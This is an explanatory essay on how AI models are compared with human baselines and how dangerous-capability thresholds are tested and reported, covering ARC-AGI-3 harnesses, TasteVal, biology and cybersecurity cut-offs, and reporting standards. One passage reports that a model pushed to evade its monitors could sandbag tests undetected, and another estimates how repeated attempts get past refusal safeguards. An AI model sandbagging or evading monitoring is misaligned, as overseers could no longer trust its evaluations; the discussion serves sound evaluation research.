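In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model with two different *harnesses*, the programs that pass information between the model and the game. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories.

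| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The harness made a difference of 36 to 60 percentage points. The adapter supplies no knowledge of how to play, and it lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts, as every human player in the study could. The title of a news article, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), therefore goes too far. The 99.9% score is arguably fairer for a comparison with people, and the 62.7% score for a comparison with a model that ran only on the standard harness.

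Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so a system can total nearly 100% without beating the median human on every level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, again with a provider adapter. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, which requires entries to run offline, scored 72.56%.

Current models' scores have passed the human reference, and the scale can no longer show by how much. Switching the reference back to the second-best player would leave room for higher scores again. The switch would probably lower Astra's scores by only a few points on levels where it beat the median comfortably, and by more where the margin was small.

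### TasteVal and the best of a few experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with much more specialized people. It uses eight AI research tasks to test "experimental taste", the ability to choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each researcher, human or model, can use up to 40 hours of compute on one H100 GPU within a limit of 120 hours.

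The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts used the same coding agent as the models but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the reference.

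The main measure compares computing time:

**Compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed, for the same score**

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach their best score and the model reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Further improvement by the model does not change the multiplier.

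Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval is above 1, so the evidence that it beats the expert reference is reasonably good, but 2.3 is a rough estimate. Claude Fable 5.1 has a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, with an interval of 0.76 to 3.81, so it may or may not beat the expert reference.

The figure for a new model is also partly indirect. A multiplier stops being informative when a model is far above or below the reference, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then convert the result using Opus 5.0's comparison with people. Errors in the comparison between Opus 5.0 and people therefore affect the figures for all of the newest models.

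### What 1x means in TasteVal

A multiplier of 1 means a model uses computing time as efficiently as the best of a few qualified people. This is a harder test than matching a typical expert, because the model's figure averages six runs per task while the human figure keeps only the best attempt. If results are normally distributed, the best of three attempts averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Using the average expert would raise Opus 5.5's multiplier, and recruiting 30 experts per task and keeping the best would lower it. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their result depends on how skilled their experts were.

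The choice of budget affects the comparison as much as the choice of people. The budget limits computing time but not thinking, so a model can generate any amount of text between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. Measured in money, the budget favors the experts. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, so equal spending would allow the model about 32 attempts for each human attempt.

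TasteVal's second measure is also an expert-normalized score, but it is based only on the final result, not speed, with a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the expert at 1. Jaffe and Sherburn average each model's runs within a task and then take the geometric mean across tasks, so the choice of expert normally doesn't change how the models rank.

A task on which no run beat the weak solution gets a score of 0.01, so that one such task doesn't reduce the overall score to zero. A model that matches the expert on seven tasks and fails the eighth completely would get 0.01^(1/8) = 0.56, or 0.42 if the minimum were 0.001. This measure has a doubling time of 14.6 months, compared with 3 months for the compute multiplier since December 2025. Models' speed at reaching expert results is improving faster than their ability to surpass those results.

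Jaffe and Sherburn list several reasons why the multiplier may overstate what models can do in real research. The most important is probably that every task comes with a quick, reliable score. On four tasks they hid the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The lower multiplier also understates how the model compares with the experts, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

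The experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment.

Multipliers on individual tasks often differ by factors of ten or more, so Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 could include tasks on which it was far less efficient than the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the task details secret so that future models can't train on them. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find out what kind of research the model is still bad at.

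## Why dangerous-capability thresholds need different statistics

Comparisons with human experts, such as TasteVal's, help show how useful a model is. Developers also use them to decide whether a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. A *dangerous-capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require such safeguards. After testing a model, the developer may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, or may make a *rule-out claim*, a statement that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Averages and medians are poor evidence for a rule-out claim because they dilute or discard the few unusual results that matter most.

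### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) define many of their thresholds by what a model could do for a certain kind of person, or in place of one:

| Developer and area | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds |
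| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Let a well-resourced team manage without a world-leading specialist |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help with known threats |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention |
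| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Attack well-protected systems without human intervention |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant |

OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. Anthropic's well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs, but it lacks specialists who might number only in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic's list of thresholds has no entry for cybersecurity.

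On December 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of its policy, 3.4, as current. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, still used the 2025 definitions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) reserves for threats that warrant its most rigorous governance and safeguards. In April, the current version (3.1) added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. The company runs early-warning tests, assesses the model more broadly, and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still depends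 on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI puts a test score in its definitions. OpenAI links test scores to its definitions with "indicative thresholds", which are cut-off scores it sets in advance for automated tests. An internal advisory group then considers the scores with other evidence, such as expert testing, and recommends what to do.

### Expert baselines in biology

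OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge for its High threshold in biology. The cut-offs come from human experts:

| Test | Human reference | Cut-off | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
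| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. PhD-level virologists, including PhD candidates, wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. According to OpenAI's account of SecureBio's results, the virologists averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds 30.8% to 31% and treats it as the 80th percentile.

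On an expert-normalized scale where 0% means no correct answers, Astra scores 252% if 100% is the average virologist's score and 180% if 100% is the cut-off. Both are percentages of an expert's score on written questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), discussing a different model's results, notes that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

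The Beam report adds that on a related test about human pathogens, the human reference comes from experts who each answered a subset of questions specific to that expert. If those subsets match each expert's field, the experts would probably score lower on the whole test, so the comparison understates the model's advantage in breadth.

An 80th percentile estimated from a small panel is unreliable. With 12 people, it depends on two or three scores. Even if OpenAI had picked its 12 scientists at random from a large population, there would be a 7% chance (0.8^12) that all of them scored below that population's true 80th percentile.

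On the tacit-knowledge test, the result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60. The adjusted score adds 16 questions that it refused or did not fully answer. SecureBio excludes refused questions in its own testing, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Only the raw score falls below the 80% cut-off. Counting refusals as successes is the safest choice for a rule-out claim, because safety training may hide knowledge that a determined user could still extract. But it can give the model credit for knowledge it doesn't have.

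The cut-offs also don't match the wording of the High threshold, which is about help for novices. Three of the four are set at a strong expert's level. On ProtocolQA, Astra scored below the top fifth of the PhD scientists, yet it could still be very useful to a novice. Passing a cut-off that high is reasonable evidence that a model has expert knowledge, but missing it is weak evidence that the model can't help a novice.

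As a precaution, OpenAI classed Astra as High after it passed three of the four cut-offs, adjusted for refusals. OpenAI had earlier given its ChatGPT agent the same classification while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence".

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI relies on expert opinion instead of expert scores. It uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. It set the cut-offs for three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of all four cut-offs, scoring 0.40 on one test with a cut-off of 0.60, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached Critical. That conclusion depends partly on whether the experts correctly guessed which scores would be concerning.

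### Cybersecurity tests and the role of experts

METR's time horizons are based on how long people, including cybersecurity professionals, take to complete tasks. OpenAI's case that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity depends instead on whether its attacks work. This suits the Critical threshold, which concerns attacks carried out without human help.

OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra as it attacked a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They checked for safety and validated the results but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

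The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. In a larger set of 226 challenges, it solved 86 but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Someone with only Irregular's results might have ruled out such attacks, but OpenAI's experts saw attacks succeed against two targets they considered hardened.

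The two teams may define "hardened" differently, and their test conditions also differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. A capable model can look safe if testers put too little effort into *elicitation*, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On September 1, after more testing, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. Being unable to rule out a capability is a much weaker finding than having shown it, but the August finding was already a good reason to tighten safeguards.

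### Low scores, high scores and the average

A model's lowest results can disprove a claim that it is competent. An assistant that handles 19 kinds of customer request perfectly but always gets refunds wrong isn't ready to work alone. For a rule-out claim, which is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the highest results matter instead, because a model that can carry out one serious attack is dangerous even if it fails at 19 others.

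A model that always succeeds on one of 20 dangerous tasks and always fails the rest has a mean score of 5%, but its median and interquartile mean are 0%. The interquartile mean leaves out the top quarter of scores, which includes the model's only success, just as leaving out the bottom quarter removed the only failure of the imaginary agent C.

Caps cause a similar problem. OpenAI's PostTrainBench Lite, which tests how well a model can train other models, uses the same formula as a human-normalized score, with an untuned base model at 0 and a professionally tuned version at 1. Any result above 1 counts as 1. The cap is sensible for measuring competence, but the results above 1 may be the most important ones for a threshold about accelerating AI research.

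### A 2% success rate over 200 attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. Most readers of a results table would conclude that it can't do the task. But if someone makes 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

**1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%**

After 35 attempts, the chance is already slightly above half. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is pass@k with k = 200. Using it here assumes the person can try again with little time or expense and can recognize a success. Both conditions are often met in software, where an attack usually either works or doesn't. In a laboratory, attempts take time and materials, and it may be hard to tell whether one has worked.

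The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same 2% chance, regardless of earlier attempts. As with pass@5, it can mislead when the rate is an average over many tasks. If half of the tasks have a 4% chance and the rest have none, the model solves only about 50% of them after 200 attempts each. Differences between tasks therefore lower the average chance of eventual success, but they also mean that the model's chance on some tasks is higher than the average.

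Learning between attempts has the opposite effect. An attacker who studies each failure has better odds on the 200th attempt than on the first. Astra's browser attack succeeded this way, by adapting a method that had worked on a less protected version.

Repeated attempts matter for safeguards as well. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cybersecurity safeguards. If ten such attempts were independent, at least one would get past the safeguards about 59% of the time. This estimate ignores OpenAI's other defenses, which include blocking responses and banning accounts. In another test, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, which is pass^k applied to safety.

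### Five steps, one of them impossible

Some harmful projects require several steps, all of which have to work. Suppose a model succeeds at five required steps with rates of 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%. The average is 80%, but the chance of completing the project is:

**1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0%**

A model that succeeds 80% of the time at each step has the same average. But if the steps are independent, it completes the project in 33% of attempts (0.8^5, the same arithmetic as pass^5).

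OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions spanning five stages of creating a biological threat, and its cut-off is 80%. If the questions are split evenly between the stages, a model could fail every question on one stage, get all the others right and score exactly 80%.

A person who can supply the missing step reverses the ranking. With a partner who always succeeds at the fifth step, the success rate of the model that always failed it rises from 0% to 100%, while the other model's rises only from 33% to 41%. A test without human help would therefore rank the wrong model as more dangerous.

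The threshold determines which steps a person can supply. Under "without human intervention", a person supplies none, while a novice might manage the routine ones. The well-resourced team in Anthropic's threshold can do almost everything except the scarce specialist's work. A model that fails at four routine steps but always succeeds at the specialist's step averages only 20% across the five, yet it could supply exactly the work this team is missing.

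Multiplying the success rates of the steps is also only an approximation. A small early mistake may ruin a later step that the model passes when it starts from perfect materials, or the model may find a route that avoids the hard step. Testing the whole chain would remove the need for this approximation, but in biology it would usually require a harmless substitute.

### No success in 60 trials

Testers who run 60 trials and see no success might want to report that the model can't do the task. However, a success rate of almost 5% would still produce 60 failures in a row one time in 20. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate p at which:

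**(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%**

A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials. The next table gives the upper limit for larger tests without a success, and what that rate would mean for someone who makes 200 independent attempts:

| Trials, all failures | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | over 99.9% |
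| 300 | 1.0% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But 60 failures alone can't rule out that the model would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. Irregular's seven hardest challenges are even weaker evidence, because if each counts as one trial, seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on similar challenges.

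More trials help only if they are reasonably independent and resemble the real situation. If the test environment lacks a necessary tool, all 60 attempts may fail for that reason, and another thousand would too.

One of OpenAI's retired biology tests may have had an elicitation problem. Each question had five candidate proteins, only one of which worked, but OpenAI didn't tell the model how many to pick. Astra scored 0.0%, and its predecessor scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would be right about 20% of the time, so Astra's zero may reflect how it interpreted the question more than what it knew about proteins.

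A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI was testing what Astra could do under pressure, so this result is not evidence that Astra sandbagged on the capability tests. But the 4.9% limit applies only if the model is trying to succeed.

The *Preparedness Framework* accepts that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound above the threshold establishes the capability, but if the bound is below the threshold, the model may still have it. Even so, if the model scores below the cut-off on every automated test, the framework lets the advisory group conclude that it lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for deeper testing, which is the better choice when scores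 are close to the cut-offs or the elicitation was weak.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

Counting occurrences of a very rare behavior takes an enormous number of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes an alternative. It studies each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query would produce an undesired behavior, instead of recording only whether it did. A query with a one-in-a-million chance then provides information even if the behavior never appears during testing.

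They focus on the largest of these probabilities, because an average over mostly harmless queries is a poor guide to the worst ones. Suppose one query in 1,000 has at least a 0.001% chance of producing the behavior, one in 10,000 at least 0.01%, one in 100,000 at least 0.1%, and one in a million at least 1%. In a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest would typically have a chance not much above 0.001%. Among a million user queries, the riskiest would probably have a chance of around 1%, a thousand times higher.

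This pattern is simplified, but the method extrapolates in a similar way. It fits an extreme-value distribution, which models how the largest value in a sample changes as the sample grows, and uses it to predict the risk at the scale of real use. Developers could also track the highest elicitation probability after release and forecast how much longer they can run the model at low risk.

The forecast depends on the test queries being representative of those users will send. Jones and co-authors suggest drawing them from past usage or a small trial release. That works better for accidental failures than for deliberate attacks, because an attacker keeps changing queries until one works. The researchers also mention searching for the worst queries during testing, which relies on different assumptions. They leave uncertainty estimates to later work, so a forecast of low risk could be badly wrong,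 and readers would have no way to tell from the forecast alone.

The method is better suited to predicting how often a model will do something than to finding out what it could do with better tools. A model that never produces a working attack when asked directly might still build one over 29 hours with 64 subagents.

### Test scores and studies of people

When a threshold is about helping people, the most direct evidence is a controlled study. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, and then compare how many in each group complete a safe version of the task:

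**Effect of assistance = success rate with the model − success rate without it**

OpenAI uses laboratory studies of this kind alongside its tests. It acknowledges that further studies could change its decision to treat Astra as High in biology.

Test scores can overstate or understate this effect. A model that beats most virologists on written questions may be little help to a novice who can't describe what went wrong or lacks the manual skill to follow the advice. But a model with a mediocre score may help a lot if it is good at the one step where people usually get stuck.

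Small studies provide only weak evidence that an effect is absent. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task without the model and 20% complete it with the model. With 20 people in each group, the expected result is two successes without the model and four with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Researchers would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they recruit only 20 per group and report "no significant difference", the model may still have doubled the success rate.

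The tools available to the comparison group also matter. OpenAI defines meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is set relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If people in the comparison group can use today's search engines, they may get AI-written answers even without the model under test. They would then do better than people with 2021 tools, and the study would underestimate help as OpenAI defines it. As with random baselines, the choice of zero point changes the result.

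An average can also hide a large effect on the people who matter most. If a model helps only the 5% of participants who already have most of the necessary skills, and raises their success rate by 60 percentage points, the average effect is three points. A study that recruits only complete beginners would miss this effect, even though Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds describe people with some training.

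## What a capability report would have to contain

Outsiders can judge a dangerous-capability test only if the developer publishes enough about it. Developers usually publish this information in a *model report*, also called a system card, released alongside the model. For years, Atari papers gave one human score per game, with little or no explanation of where it came from. A report used to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards has to contain much more, and researchers and governments have begun to write down what it should include.

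### A standard for model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They took advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report must give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Scores that would show the model has or lacks the capability |
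| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, and who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | Active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or highest score, with its uncertainty |
| Baselines | 5 | Number and qualifications of the human participants |
| Interpretation | 5 | Evidence that would have led to a different conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, or half a point if it gives only the minimum. Information in a separate paper doesn't count, which is sensible because many Atari papers cite the *Nature* article for human scores that are not in it.

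STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer who describes a test carefully could earn full marks even if the test is bad or the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. But a reader would at least have a chance to spot the mistake.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test. The count was 11 of 23 for the best-documented test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, and at most 5 of 19 for any test in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports missed the same seven criteria. Among other things, they lacked example questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

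The three graders had all helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of a good report, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their sample is also old, and they believe that reporting has become more detailed since. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, for instance, gives a human reference for each laboratory-knowledge test.

### Describing the human reference

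When a report compares a model with people, McCaslin and colleagues want three kinds of information about them:

- **The participants.** The report must give their number and qualifications. For full credit it must also explain how the developer recruited them and disclose any likely bias, such as drawing every expert from one research group.
- **Their scores.** The report must give a summary of human performance. Full credit requires a measure of uncertainty and an account of any differences between the test the people took and the one the model took.
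- **The conditions.** The report must give the time allowed and the resources available, such as internet access. Full credit requires the incentives and the time people actually spent on a typical question.

The DMLab-30 human scores would not meet the requirements for participants and conditions. The Atari tester's scores would do better, but they lack a measure of uncertainty.

Much of the reasoning behind these items comes from a 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and co-authors, which includes a reporting checklist. McCaslin and colleagues draw on it to criticize current practice. Samples are often too small to give a stable human score. Some reports describe a model as above the human average without defining which humans they mean. Researchers sometimes give human participants a shortened test to save money, which makes human and model scores harder to compare. Wei and co-authors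 recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance, and they warn that poor incentives can substantially lower human scores.

In one of STREAM's invented examples, fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 66% would be above the experts' average, but because 66% falls within that interval, the data wouldn't show that the model was better than a typical expert.

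Details about human scores are often missing in a neighbouring field, tests in which models answer questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced such tests. Fifty-two of them had no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one paper gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

They then measured how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these tests. People got 66.9% right when they glimpsed the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the first human score and six beat the second. The models and questions were the same in both comparisons, so a paper could have reported seven of the models as better or worse than people by choosing the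 viewing conditions.

Kang and colleagues could not always reproduce published human scores. On a test about small details in large pictures, the published score is about 99%, but their participants never averaged more than 61%. Their participants could not zoom in, which may explain part of the gap, and they answered only a sample of the questions in a simplified format. The original paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether its human study was run well.

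In a dangerous-capability report, testing people under conditions that hold them back makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Giving experts generous conditions has the opposite effect, especially if the threshold is about novices.

### When there is no human score

Experts are expensive, and some biological tasks are too hazardous or legally restricted to give to volunteers. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) therefore allows a report without a human baseline if the developer explains the omission and offers another way to interpret the score. The two main reasons it accepts are that a human study isn't feasible and that one wouldn't be informative, for example because weaker models already far outscore experts. For full credit, the developer must support the reason with evidence such as a rough cost estimate.

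One substitute is a panel of experts who agree on which scores would be worrying. OpenAI's survey for its Critical threshold in biology served a similar purpose. A developer whose model is well behind the leaders can instead compare it with a stronger model. This takes little work, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each comparison can look reassuring while the models keep improving. If each new model is 10% better than the last, the eighth new model is more than twice as good as the original.

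Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. That is far more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini. They disclose that one comparison is unfair to the experts, because people taking the virology test had to pick every correct statement, while the model only had to pick one. Copying a human score from another paper is better than having none only if the people and the model took the same test.

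The cost objection is weaker for thresholds about novices, because the most relevant people to test are novices, who are cheaper to hire than experts. One of STREAM's invented examples sets the cut-off at 60%, the score of science undergraduates, and treats any lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting.

### What official guidance adds

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends choosing a statistic that fits the test's purpose: average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. For a rule-out claim, the worst case is the model's most successful result.

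Under the guidance, evaluators should also record every change they make to prompts and settings during elicitation, including the ones they abandon, and should tune the setup on questions that don't count toward the final score. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. That prevents a developer from fitting the setup to the answers, but it can leave very little evidence, since a 60-question test would have only 12 to 18 questions left. If a model failed all 15 questions in a final test, with one attempt at each, its true success rate could still be as high as 18%, by the same arithmetic as for 60 failed trials.

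This document covers only automated tests. It leaves out the interpretation of results and studies of people working with a model, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity rested on an agent test, a kind this document doesn't cover.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmark tests and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: choosing a test, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks to illustrate a statistical method for estimating uncertainty, which often gives more precise error bars than current techniques.

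Guidance on studies of people is less advanced. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on November 24. "SI" means superintelligence, and "uplift" means the help a model gives its users. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, so the draft may still change.

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the result should not come from a fault in the test, it should carry over to real conditions, and someone else should be able to get it again. The last two would be hard to demonstrate for a human score from undescribed players. But a developer can't tell from these principles alone whether to compare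 a model with novices, typical experts or the best expert available.

In August, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, but it did not release the document or its metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore can't tell whether the framework uses a human reference.

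### A minimum list

These standards, together with the failures of Atari and DMLab-30 reporting, suggest eight things that a capability report should contain:

1. The exact claim and the threshold, both fixed before testing. The report should give the scores that would count as crossing the threshold and those that would rule the capability out.
2. A human reference that matches the threat. A threshold about novices needs novices, and one about replacing a rare specialist needs that kind of specialist.
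3. The spread of human scores. An average of 60% could come from a group in which everyone scores about 60%, or from one that includes both beginners and masters.
4. Results for every task. McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to plot the whole distribution but don't require it. A performance profile alone would not identify the tasks.
5. The lowest and highest results, as well as the average.
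6. The elicitation effort and the number of attempts. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% with the standard setup and 63.7% with extra software, more computing resources and the best of five attempts. If the 15 imaginary experts had taken the same test, the change of setup alone would lift the model from below their average to above it.
7. Uncertainty bounds for the model and the people, including an upper limit wherever the model never succeeded.
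8. The result that would have changed the decision. When a developer runs several tests, this means explaining how they combine.

The last item is a statement of how the evidence as a whole could have led to a higher or lower risk level. STREAM's example is a rule that raises the risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. In spring 2025, Anthropic already published cut-offs for individual benchmarks, but Reed and colleagues wanted a statement that covered all the evidence together.

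Reed and colleagues don't ask for a binding rule, because they agree with developers who might object that one is too rigid for a young science. A developer can change its mind after seeing the results, as long as it publishes the original rule and explains the change. Readers can then judge whether the new interpretation responds to the evidence or avoids an inconvenient result.

The report must also state exactly which version of each test it used. OpenAI's report on o3 used the easier, one-answer version of the virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, the test's developers later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1, a difference the easier version didn't show.

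### The same test, reported twice

Suppose a company tests an imaginary Model M on ten simulated cyberattacks and publishes this:

> We tested Model M on ten simulated cyberattacks. It scored 40% of expert level, so it has not reached our threshold for extra safeguards.

With the items on the list, the report might read as follows:

> Model M needs extra safeguards because it reliably completes an attack that people without security training can't manage alone. Before testing, we registered our rule with an outside evaluator. The model would cross the threshold by succeeding in at least 10 of 20 attempts at any task that no more than one of 20 novices completed. We would rule the capability out only after 300 failures, with no success, at each of those tasks. Any other result would mean more testing. The novices were 20 students who could program but had never studied security, and the experts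 were 12 professionals who test companies' defenses for a living. Each person had two hours per task, internet access without AI tools, and a bonus for every success. Individual experts completed between three and nine of the ten tasks. We switched off the model's safeguards and gave it the same tools and time, with a short instruction that a novice could have written. We spent two weeks improving the setup on other tasks. The table below shows the results. At 95% confidence, the model's success rate on task B is at least 86%, and the novices' is at most 14%. The model's rate on each of tasks G to J could also be as high as 14%. With better tools, its successes on task C rose from 4 to 9, so other results may be too low as well. Our conclusion depends on task B, and we would have tested further if the model had succeeded there fewer than 10 times.
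>
> | Task | Novices who succeeded (of 20) | Experts who succeeded (of 12) | Model's successes (of 20 attempts) |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | A | 6 | 12 | 20 |
> | B | 0 | 3 | 20 |
> | C | 3 | 11 | 4 |
> | D | 1 | 10 | 2 |
> | E | 0 | 8 | 1 |
> | F | 0 | 6 | 1 |
> | G | 0 | 6 | 0 |
> | H | 0 | 7 | 0 |
> | I | 0 | 5 | 0 |
> | J | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both reports describe the same 200 attempts by the model. It succeeded in 48 of them, or 24%, while the experts succeeded in 60% of theirs. If no successes counts as zero, the expert-normalized score is 24 / 60 = 40%. The calculation is correct, but the average counts the 20 successes on task B the same as the 20 on task A, a task that nearly a third of the novices could already do.

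The headline score also depends heavily on who the model is compared with. The same model is at 27% of the best expert's level, 80% of the weakest expert's and 480% of the average novice's. A company could choose whichever comparison made it sound cautious or reassuring.

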